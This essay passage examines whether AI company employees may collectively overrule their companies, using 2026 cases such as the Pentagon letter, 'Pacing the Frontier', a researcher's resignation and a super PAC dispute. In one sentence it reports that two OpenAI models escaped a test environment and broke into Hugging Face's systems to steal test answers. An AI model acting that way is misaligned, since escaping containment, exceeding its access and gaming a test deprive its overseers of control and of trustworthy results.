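That February, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow the armed forces "all lawful use" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI and Google, so employees at those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to permit the same two uses.

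The letter soon had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. About half the signatories stayed anonymous, but the organisers, who worked for neither company, had verified that all of them were current employees. By 10 March, the letter had nearly 900 signatures. In it, the signatories called for a refusal but did not threaten to quit.

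The signatories wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". A company that turns down a military contract alone loses the money and sees a rival take the work, as Google did with Maven. If every leading company refuses, no rival is left to take the work, so each company gives up less by agreeing with its staff. An agreement between employees of competing companies could therefore lower C, which no single workforce can do by itself.

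The letter seemed to be working at first. On the evening of Thursday 26 February, the day employees signed it, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes the memo, in which Altman also said he wanted a deal. He would ask for a contract covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of excluded uses. OpenAI also wanted researchers with security clearances to monitor how the military used its models. Altman promised to consult the company's safety teams and hold a meeting for all staff.

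OpenAI reached its deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The terms it published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes and excluded autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Nolan describes OpenAI as seemingly accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". On 2 March, after criticism from inside and outside the company, Altman announced an amendment under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

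The employees therefore got clearer wording on surveillance but little on weapons, and not the joint refusal they had asked for. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying the two issues deserved more deliberation than they got. It is unclear how much staff pressure contributed to the amendment, because OpenAI was also facing a public outcry. Altman's memo is better evidence of employees' influence, because he evidently thought he had to explain himself to them before signing. However, he presented the red lines as long-standing company policy, not as a concession.

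The government had also made refusing riskier. It cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting their competitor's challenge, arguing that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American industry. But executives now knew that siding with their staff could lose a company much more than one contract.

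### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint campaign of 2026 addressed the US government. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, employees of several companies warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324.

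None of the statement's signatories threatened to resign, and there was no company decision to reverse. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Many signatories were also company leaders, including Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, it could not be a veto over him. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

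*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count of signatures by company from the evening of 28 July. The workforce figures come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 10% | 546 of roughly 5,600 employees |
| OpenAI | about 3% | 350 of roughly 10,500 |
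| Google DeepMind | about 2% | 199 of roughly 10,200 |

Seniority partly makes up for the small shares, since the signatories included many of the researchers a company would find hardest to replace. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had asked for about as much as they could without losing signatures. People who opposed slowing down now could still sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that the wording was too soft, because phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many signatories were worried about human extinction. Both are probably right, since a vague request attracts support but also lets executives endorse it without changing their plans.

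Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training that summer, partly in response to growing concern, which the July statement had expressed. But shortly before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes OpenAI's partial pause to that incident. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the statement came out.

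### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 without asking it to reverse a particular decision or offering to stay if it changed course. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit first and voice afterwards. Coxon had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and wrote in a post about leaving that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

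Coxon objected to competition more than misconduct. Coxon argued that researchers at these companies can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a less careful rival to overtake them if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a choice alone. Speaking to Axios, Coxon reported never having seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure.

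Two senior colleagues publicly agreed and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

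Their support made the resignation harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares that were two months from vesting (becoming Coxon's to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The post had more than 115 million views within days. Anthropic had not responded when The Next Web covered the story, and the early reporting doesn't link any policy change to the resignation. Hubinger's position suggests why such a warning has so little effect on a company. Someone who thinks the risk is above 10% but believes Anthropic is handling it better than a rival would has a reason to stay and keep working, so the company loses little from having such critics.

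### OpenAI's super PAC dispute

The dispute over Greg Brockman's political donations is the hardest case to judge. In 2025, Brockman and his wife Anna promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates and has campaigned against supporters of stricter regulation. They gave $25 million that year, about a third of the $75.8 million the group had raised by the end of June 2026.

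OpenAI staff began complaining about the Brockmans' donation to the super PAC in February 2026, and some saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more regulation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company would not make similar gifts because it wanted to control its own political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). Meanwhile, the super PAC told The New York Times to expect the Brockmans' second $25 million by the end of March, but the money did not arrive.

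In May, employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the group, an employee told Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. The company dropped its support within weeks and endorsed the much stronger transparency bill.

On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a public statement about the super PAC. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the super PAC nor could see into its operations. Some employees welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said he disliked much of what he had heard about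 the group.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the separation was less complete than the statement suggested. Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who ran its sister organisation, Build American AI, had named OpenAI as one of four funders and said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given money to either organisation.

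About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He also said he was thinking about how to "turn the ship" and had no plans to give more "at this time". He made no public announcement.

In July, reporters learned that seven OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Brockman's. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) gives the amounts: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, contributed $200,000, and Wolfe was among those who gave $5,000. If the staff's criticism did persuade Brockman to keep the second $25 million, then in dollar terms it helped their side over a hundred times as much as their donations did.

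The New York Times broke the news of Brockman's decision on 30 September. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited employees in its headline and drew on internal Slack messages. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) gave more weight to the public backlash. Voters had turned against AI and data centres, and the super PAC's support had become a liability for candidates.

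The best evidence that the employees influenced the decision is the Slack message. Brockman wrote it to them soon after they had confronted Lehane, and he mentioned the effect on "people here". Some of the backlash that Yildirim describes also came too late to explain a decision made by June. For example, about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party in September to refuse the group's money.

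However, Brockman had good reason to tell annoyed colleagues he was listening, whatever his real motives. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and the second payment was already late before the May meeting. That delay doesn't rule out staff pressure, since the complaints had started in February, but it means that neither the meeting nor the June discussion can be the whole explanation. Other donors seem to have lost enthusiasm too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the super PAC reported no new donations from July to September.

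Those filings also mean that Brockman's decision held at least until the end of September. Staff pressure was probably one of the main causes, and perhaps the one he felt most directly. Only he knows whether he would have paid without that pressure. The super PAC still had tens of millions of dollars to spend on the midterm elections.

### Which cases were vetoes

The table applies the four conditions for an employee veto to these seven cases.

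| Case | Who acted | Decision by those in charge? | Organised? | Credible cost of refusing? | Changed because of staff? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed, a dozen resigned | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | The weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Ethics council, 2019 | Over 2,000 signed | Yes | Yes | Probably | Largely, with outside critics | Yes |
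| Israeli cloud contract, 2024 | Sit-ins, about 50 fired | Yes | Yes | No | No change | Nothing to last |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 900 signed | Still under negotiation | Yes | Doubtful | Some wording at OpenAI, perhaps | Google later signed its own deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,300 signed | No | Yes | No | No known change | Nothing to last |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | One left, two colleagues backed the warning | No | No | No | No known change | Nothing to last |
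| Super PAC dispute, 2026 | Critics at a meeting and on Slack, seven donors | A personal decision | Loosely | Unclear | Partly | At least until September 2026 |

Only Project Maven comes close to meeting all four conditions, and the ethics council is the next closest. The super PAC dispute fits the first condition poorly, as well as the last, because Brockman was spending his own money. If employees did stop him, they were controlling a colleague's private politics rather than a company decision. Their effect on OpenAI's support for the Illinois bills is closer to what the test is meant to detect, though there too the company had other reasons to change its position.

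The two strongest cases are also the two oldest, even though AI researchers now earn much more and companies compete hard for them. One explanation is that companies now have more to lose by giving in. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, but by 2026 refusing the Pentagon meant giving up a large market and risking what had happened to Anthropic, so C had risen along with the researchers' value. Employees also did little to raise p. No large group in the 2026 campaigns said it would leave unless the company changed course, so executives could reasonably guess that most signatories would stay.

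The cases on this list are a biased sample, so they don't show how often employees succeed. They became known because someone published a letter, leaked a message or resigned in public. The list misses some of the most effective uses of leverage, such as when a manager drops a plan after three researchers object privately. It also misses private complaints that managers ignored, which may be far more common.

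The sample is probably skewed by subject too. Employees who want to stop a weapons contract have good reason to seek publicity. Those who want higher pay, more computing power for their project or an earlier release date can ask their manager, with a rival's job offer in hand. AI researchers almost certainly bargain over pay more than anything else, and they don't need an open letter to do it. The public record therefore probably overstates how often employees use their leverage for ethical reasons and understates how often they use it out of self-interest.

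## Whether employees have a right to overrule company decisions

Google's staff in 2018 and OpenAI's in 2023 had enough leverage to change what their companies did. Whether they had a right to do so is a separate question, and people who argue about it often start by mistaking approval of such revolts for proof of the right.

### Acceptance and entitlement

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but their account of ruling also fits an employee veto. Ruling, as they define it, includes securing compliance by attaching negative consequences to non-compliance, which employees do when they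 say they will leave unless a board changes its decision.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of acceptance: pragmatic, based on the audience's self-interest; moral, based on approval; and cognitive, where people find an arrangement comprehensible or take it for granted. OpenAI's investors presumably accepted the 2023 revolt for pragmatic reasons, since it brought back the chief executive they wanted. Outsiders who cheered the Project Maven letter accepted it on moral grounds, because they approved of its aim. If executives get used to clearing military deals with their researchers first, people may eventually take the practice for granted. But acceptance doesn't show that employees have a right to overrule the company, since people have often accepted rulers who had no right to rule.

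The normative test is harder to pass. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate institution gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, meaning reasons that hold whatever people think of a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules, for example, has a reason to follow even the silly ones. So anyone who thinks employees have a right to overrule a board must also think the board has some reason to give way even when the employees are wrong. Few defenders of the Maven letter would go that far, because they would defend it by saying the employees were right about drones.

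That is a judgement about results. Someone judging by procedure would ask who made the decision, how they made it, and whether the people it binds had a say. Buchanan and Keohane warn against relying on results alone, because people disagree about justice, and if everyone supports only the institutions that deliver their own idea of it, no institution gets enough support to work. But they also hold that an institution loses its claim to support if it persists in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights.

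People have offered at least five arguments that employees have a right to overrule company decisions. Two are about refusing to take part, and three are about who should decide.

### Anyone may quit, so everyone may quit together

1. Each employee may resign, for any reason.
2. What each person may do alone, a group may do together.
3. People who may do something may also announce that they will do it, and on what conditions.
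4. Employees may therefore jointly threaten to resign unless a decision changes.

Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, describe similar reasoning about consumers. In a market economy, people are free not to deal with a firm. If they may stop buying from it because of price or brand image, it would be odd if they could not also do so because of how it treats its workers.

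The second premise is the weak one. A shop may raise its prices, but shops that agree to raise theirs together break competition law in most countries, because together they have power that none has alone. Critics of boycotts raise related worries, which Mills and Saprai describe but set aside. Buying power is unequal, so boycotts can give wealthy people extra influence over matters that voters should settle. Boycotters can also punish a firm out of proportion to what it did, and they follow no agreed standard of evidence. The worry about evidence applies closely to November 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded the directors' resignations before anyone outside the board had examined the allegations. *Political consumer activism and democratic legitimacy* describes the general worry as the illegitimate conversion of market power into political power, and a leading AI researcher has far more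 market power than a shopper.

A threat by employees to resign together is arguably coercive too. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña use the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, on which one person coerces another by getting them to comply through a credible threat of an undesirable consequence. Nozick's own example is a threat to get somebody fired, but the definition applies equally well when employees threaten their employer with mass resignation. If employers need to justify their power to dismiss people, then employees also need to justify their power to leave together.

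Defenders can answer that some coercion is justified. *Ethical Consumerism* (MacDonald and Barry, 2018) defends what critics call market vigilantism. In *Quitting Work but Not the Job* (2016), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that strikes are a way for workers to resist domination, because they have to take a job with some employer and then submit to the arbitrary authority of managers. This defence is strongest for people with poor alternatives. Tribune's *The Only Effective Strike Is a Disruptive Strike* (2023) points out that scarce and highly skilled workers can stop production with little coercion and no significant law-breaking, while workers who are easy to replace often cannot. AI researchers are therefore among the workers best able to strike and least in need of a strike to escape domination.

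Employees who really mean to leave don't need Gourevitch's defence of the right to strike. That right is puzzling because strikers refuse to work but still claim their jobs, whereas someone who resigns claims nothing more from the employer. OpenAI's staff were somewhere in between, because they threatened to leave but mainly wanted to stay under a different board.

A modest version of the argument survives these objections. Employees do nothing wrong merely by saying together that they will leave, if they mean it. But the board has no duty to keep them.

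### Nobody should have to take part in serious harm

1. Nobody should have to take part in serious wrongdoing.
2. People who build a system take part in what its owner does with it, even if the owner could have managed without them.
3. Employees may therefore refuse to work on a system that they reasonably believe will do serious wrong.

The second premise draws on the philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, which Mills and Saprai adopt. Kutz thinks that a firm's dependence on its customers is enough to implicate them in its wrongdoing, even though no single customer makes a difference. An engineer who trains a targeting system has a much closer connection to the harm than a customer does.

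Mills and Saprai think complicity is only part of the explanation, because people rarely boycott every firm that does wrong. They boycott over wrongs that clash with commitments they already have. A vegetarian who objects to cruelty has an extra reason, which other shoppers lack, to avoid cosmetics tested on animals. That reason is moral integrity, and Mills and Saprai believe it can sometimes justify even breaking a contract, provided the commitment is sincere, reasonable and moral, so a strong dislike of the product's design would not qualify.

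Sincere and reasonable people disagree about what conscience requires. One researcher feels complicit in building weapons, while a colleague feels complicit in leaving a democracy's soldiers with worse weapons. No company could operate if both had a veto. The best answer to this conflict is that conscience gives people a right over their own labour but not over anyone else's. The company can move the objector to another project and give the work to the colleague, so that neither imposes anything on the other.

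### From refusing to steering

That reply makes the argument defensible by narrowing it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, refused to take part herself. The people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted their companies to turn the work down even if other employees were willing to do it. Freedom to quit and freedom of conscience fully cover Kalinowski's refusal, but they don't cover the signatories' demand, because it concerns how other people spend their working hours.

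Mills and Saprai observe that boycotters can withhold their own trade and try to persuade others but, unlike blockaders, cannot stop others from buying. Mills and Saprai also consider it a strength of their view that it justifies boycotts with almost no chance of success. This is a limitation for an employee veto, because if a refusal is right whether or not the company changes course, its being right cannot show that the company ought to change course.

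Switching projects often doesn't stop an AI company's employees from contributing to work they object to, because the same model may serve both hospitals and armies, and everyone who improves it helps both. Some objectors will therefore have to leave the company, but that doesn't give them a right to decide for the people who stay.

A right to refuse work justifies a right to overrule company decisions only if employees also have a better claim than the directors to decide the matter. They might have one because they know more, because the company made them a promise, or because the company governs them.

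### Employees know the risks best

1. Whoever best understands a danger should have the final say on whether to accept it.
2. Employees of AI companies understand the dangers of AI better than directors, investors or officials do.
3. They should therefore be able to overrule directors about those dangers.

The Brookings essay comes close to claiming that employees have a right to overrule company decisions. It calls them society's "first line of defense and its last", and argues that they know which fixes would help and which would backfire, can act much faster than legislators, and have less incentive than their bosses to put the share price above everything else.

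The second premise is true of some employees on some questions. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities knows more about them than a director who reads a summary. But a staff letter counts the signatures of recruiters, salespeople and safety researchers equally. In November 2023 the dispute was over whether Altman had been honest with the board, and the directors knew far more about that than most of the staff. Hiring also skews what a workforce believes. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build rarely apply for jobs building it, and Brookings mentions an urge at some AI companies to hire only "true believers".

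The first premise is weaker. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient, but the patient still decides, because the odds do not determine which risks are worth taking. Researchers who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% can still disagree about whether to accept that risk, and their training gives them no special standing on that question. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the means and nobody else is acting. Slow legislatures may be a reason to reform legislatures rather than to give employees a veto.

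The argument from expertise is strongest in emergencies. An engineer who sees cracks spreading through a bridge may close the road without asking anyone, because there is no time to ask and closing it leaves the final decision to others. Staff who discover a dangerous capability in a model about to be released would have a similarly strong case for holding it back while outsiders examine the evidence. Employees with the relevant expertise can therefore be justified in imposing a temporary pause, but that expertise does not entitle the engineer to choose the route of the next road or the staff to choose the chief executive.

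### The company promised them a mission

1. The company recruited people by promising to pursue a public mission.
2. They relied on the promise when they took the job.
3. People may hold others to promises on which they have relied.
4. The company's decision breaks the promise.
5. Employees may therefore insist that the company reverse it.

OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity is an obvious example. The fourth premise was the problem in 2023, because the directors and the staff both appealed to this mission. People can use a mission that vague to justify almost any demand if they also decide what it means.

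OpenAI's recruits had also joined a company whose nonprofit board had the final say. Like the member of Buchanan and Keohane's club, they had agreed to a procedure as well as a purpose. An employee who cites the promise to justify overruling the board is disregarding the procedure that came with it.

Employees can reply that they no longer have to defer to a board that has abandoned the purpose for which they agreed to defer. Mills and Saprai defend a similar right for someone who signs a contract and then discovers that the other side is doing serious wrong. The argument is strongest when a company drops a specific written commitment, as Google did with its weapons pledge in February 2025, because employees can point to the text with little need for interpretation. Even then, a right to protest or to leave without penalty is easier to defend than a right to set the new policy. And if the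 company's mission is to benefit humanity, abandoning it lets down many people besides the staff.

### People should have a say in the firm that governs them

1. People who live under an authority that gives them orders and punishes disobedience should have a say in how it governs.
2. A firm is such an authority for its employees.
3. Employees should therefore have a say in governing the firm.

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in businesses. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compared employers to governments that are not accountable to the people they govern.

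González-Ricoy and Magaña explain that a firm has authority over its employees that it lacks over other people it affects. A factory that releases toxic fumes limits what its neighbours can do with their lives, and it may limit its workers in the same way. But it also tells its workers what to do, replacing their aims with its own for half their waking hours. Firms need this open-ended authority because renegotiating everyone's contract whenever the market shifted would cost too much. The law therefore cannot remove this authority without removing the firm, so workers need some control over how managers use it.

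AI researchers are a hard case because a person who can easily get an equally good job elsewhere hardly seems to be under anyone's authority. Dahl himself thought workplace democracy was more useful to unskilled workers than to skilled and mobile ones, who already have a lot of influence. González-Ricoy and Magaña respond with an imaginary EU citizen, Wealthy, who can move to another member state without losing anything. Most people would think it wrong to take away Wealthy's vote for that reason. Similarly, a researcher with several job offers still takes orders during working hours, and so still has a claim to a say, despite needing it less than most workers do.

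The gap between having a say and having a veto is larger. In a democracy, people have equal votes, follow a procedure they know in advance, and accept that they may lose. In an exit threat, a researcher whom the company cannot replace counts for much more than an office manager, and the signatories do not intend to lose. The threat may also leave out people who work under the company's orders but are not on its staff. González-Ricoy and Magaña would include contractors who depend on a single company, but the 97% figure for OpenAI's signatories is a share of its employees.

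This is therefore a good argument for giving workers votes, either for board seats or for a workers' chamber like the one the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras has proposed. It lends little support to threats to quit, and if anything counts against them, because employees who had votes and lost would have a reason to accept the result.

### The public has no vote in a staff letter

All five arguments start from what a company owes its employees or what employees know, but other people have claims too. Moriarty (2010) concluded in *Participation in the Workplace* that two common reasons for giving employees a say, protecting their interests and respecting their autonomy, apply at least as strongly to some suppliers and community members as to certain employees. Some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone, so the community affected by AI companies' decisions is the whole world.

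The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian and illustrate it with a novel in which a Texas billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, and the people who live there have no say. The employees of an AI company are in the position of the gun's crew. If the crew refused to fire it, or refused to stop, that could be good or bad for the people in the path of the storms, but they would still have had no say.

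Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it would give a vote to a very large number of people. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also recalled a Latin American friend who had suggested, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that kind of implication. He argues that nobody can know whom a decision will actually affect until the decision is known, and that depends on who gets to vote. The only coherent version of the principle therefore includes everyone the decision might possibly affect. For example, if a vote stops the release of a dangerous model, the people the model would have harmed are never harmed, so a rule that counted only those actually affected would have excluded them from the vote.

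Goodin's critics disagree about where his argument goes wrong. David Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), defends the narrower version of the principle, which counts only people whom a decision actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then cannot be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

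The principle is just as contentious when applied to companies. Philipp Stehr, in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, considers it the right one for corporations. González-Ricoy and Magaña object that it would give a company's competitors a vote. They also borrow Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who is deeply affected by the other person's choice of whom to marry but gets no vote on it. They think regulation will often protect outsiders better than votes would. *Defining the demos* similarly recommends limiting what a group may do to outsiders and worrying less about who makes the decision. Even Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, says the principle settles only who should vote, not which matters should be put to a vote.

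Employees do not gain much of a right to overrule company decisions whether Goodin or the critics are right. If Goodin is right, the whole world should have a say in the riskiest decisions, and a company's staff are a tiny part of the world. If the critics are right, the law should limit the risks a company may impose, and its staff have no more right than its directors to waive those limits. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* examines giving more votes to people with more at stake, but this would not help employees much either. They have more at stake than outsiders in their pay and hours, but about the same as anyone else in whether humanity survives.

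Employees might still speak for the public informally. Prindle Institute's *The Right to Strike* criticises the assumption that hospital administrators care about patients and nurses don't, and points out that the understaffing that drives nurses to strike can also harm patients. AI researchers can likewise care about the public. But nurses are credible partly because outsiders can compare staffing levels with patient outcomes. AI employees who publish their evidence give the public a similar chance to judge, whereas those who ask the public to trust them are claiming an authority that nobody gave them. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" took their concerns to a government that at least some of the public had elected. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their way within two days, before the public could form a view.

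Neither employees nor directors have a mandate from the public. The employees' lack of one removes one reason for preferring their decision, but it does not establish that the board's decision should stand.

### The same letter about two decisions

Suppose 95% of an AI company's staff sign a letter saying they will move to a rival within a week unless the board reverses a decision. The board may have paused a powerful new model that the staff want released, or approved a release that the staff want stopped. The staff have the same job offers, set the same deadline and are equally sincere in both cases. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* poses a similar problem about boycotts. If consumers may press companies to treat animals better, may they also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill?

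| Argument | Staff demand release | Staff demand a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone may quit together | They may leave | They may leave |
| Nobody should take part in harm | Hardly applies, because a pause asks nobody to do anything harmful | They may refuse to work on the release |
| Employees know the risks best | No support for overriding a pause, if expertise justifies only a brake | Supports a temporary halt |
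| The company promised a mission | Depends on who interprets the mission | Depends on who interprets the mission |
| People should have a say in their firm | Supports a vote, not a veto | Supports a vote, not a veto |
| Everyone affected should have a say | Nobody asked the public | Nobody asked the public |

People who worry about AI will mostly approve of the letter demanding a halt and dislike the one demanding a faster release. People who think delay causes deaths may feel the opposite. Both letters have the same signatures and contain the same threat, so anyone who approves of only one is judging by results. That is a respectable position, but it has little to do with employees' rights. Someone who holds it should be just as pleased when a court or regulator stops the release, and has no grounds to complain that a board ignored its staff when the staff wanted to go faster.

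A defender of the halt letter can argue that imposing a risk on outsiders requires a justification that holding back does not, and that a company can lift a pause next month but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This asymmetry also explains the two rows of the table where the letters differ. It is a better basis for a decision than favouring one's own side, because anyone can apply it before knowing the outcome. But it is still a judgement about the decision's effects, and it would favour a cautious investor or director as much as a cautious employee. It also gives the wrong answer when delay is dangerous, for example when the model would help repair security flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

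Someone who judges purely by procedure must accept both letters or reject both, and neither option is attractive. Accepting both means tolerating a workforce that forces the release of a model its board considers dangerous. Rejecting both means telling employees that they may resign one at a time but must not pressure the company as a group, even to prevent a catastrophe.

The minimum standard that Buchanan and Keohane set for institutions suggests a better answer. Employees would normally leave the decision to those with formal authority, and would argue, refuse or resign if they disagreed. They could jointly overrule the board only when its decision would be gravely wrong, for example because it would violate basic rights or expose many people to a serious risk of death. This right to resist in extreme cases would be much narrower than a general right to decide. Its weakness is that the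 employees themselves would judge which cases are extreme.

### When the demand comes from an elected government

An elected government can claim to speak for the public in a way that a board cannot. In February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept all lawful uses of their models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Hegseth later accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a post that the newsletter Public Notice quoted. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reported the military's position that it decides how to use AI just as it decides how to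 use any weapon it buys.

The democratic objection to Anthropic's refusal also applies to the employees of Google and OpenAI who wanted their companies to refuse. Nearly 900 people signed their letter, while tens of millions had voted for the president whose department the signers opposed.

The harder a supplier or researcher is to replace, the more their refusal resembles a veto. A supplier who declines to sell is arguably not commanding the army if the army can buy elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, Axios reported, but its model was not a full substitute for Claude, which was then the only AI model in the military's most sensitive work.

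Another answer is that the Pentagon is only part of an elected government. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to accept these terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* complained that "some men in a room" were setting the rules for AI in warfare "with no democratic input". Four senators from both parties, all with senior roles in defence policy, urged the two sides to keep negotiating. Another senator, Edward Markey, wrote to Hegseth that humans must continue to make decisions to use deadly force (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). Employees who opposed the Pentagon's terms were therefore resisting a department's negotiating position, which is easier to defend than resisting a statute.

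The government threatened to use the law. Common Dreams reported that Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt its product to the military's needs. When Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk instead, Anthropic called the step legally unsound and said it would challenge any such label in court.

Some people defend refusal by comparing engineers with soldiers. Salon (2026) quoted the view that constitutional protections depend on people in the armed forces who would disobey illegal orders. Fully autonomous weapons would remove those people from the decision, so engineers might have to refuse in their place. But the comparison covers only illegal orders, and the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, some of which the employees wanted to exclude. The employees may well be right that the law has fallen behind the technology, but they were still asking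 a company to impose a rule that the legislature had not passed.

Each person clearly still has the right to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane list freedom from forced occupations among the least controversial human rights, so even a government with every right to rule would have to find someone willing to build weapons rather than force a particular researcher to do it.

Suppose an elected government orders AI companies to stop training larger models, and 95% of the staff at one of them vow to carry on. Many people who admired the February letter would want these employees to obey. That is consistent if they admired the letter as a refusal to take part. Employees are entitled to withhold the labour a government needs for a weapon, but a pause requires no labour, so neither conscience nor the freedom to quit gives them a reason to keep training. They could still resign, campaign or sue. People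 who admired the letter because they thought the staff knew better than the government would have to side with the staff in both cases.

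## Whom employees answer to when they change a decision

If employees may overrule a board when its decision is gravely wrong, somebody should be able to judge afterwards whether they were right. A director who decides badly can be sued or lose their seat. It is much less clear who could question several hundred people who signed a staff letter, or what would happen to them if they were wrong.

### What accountability requires

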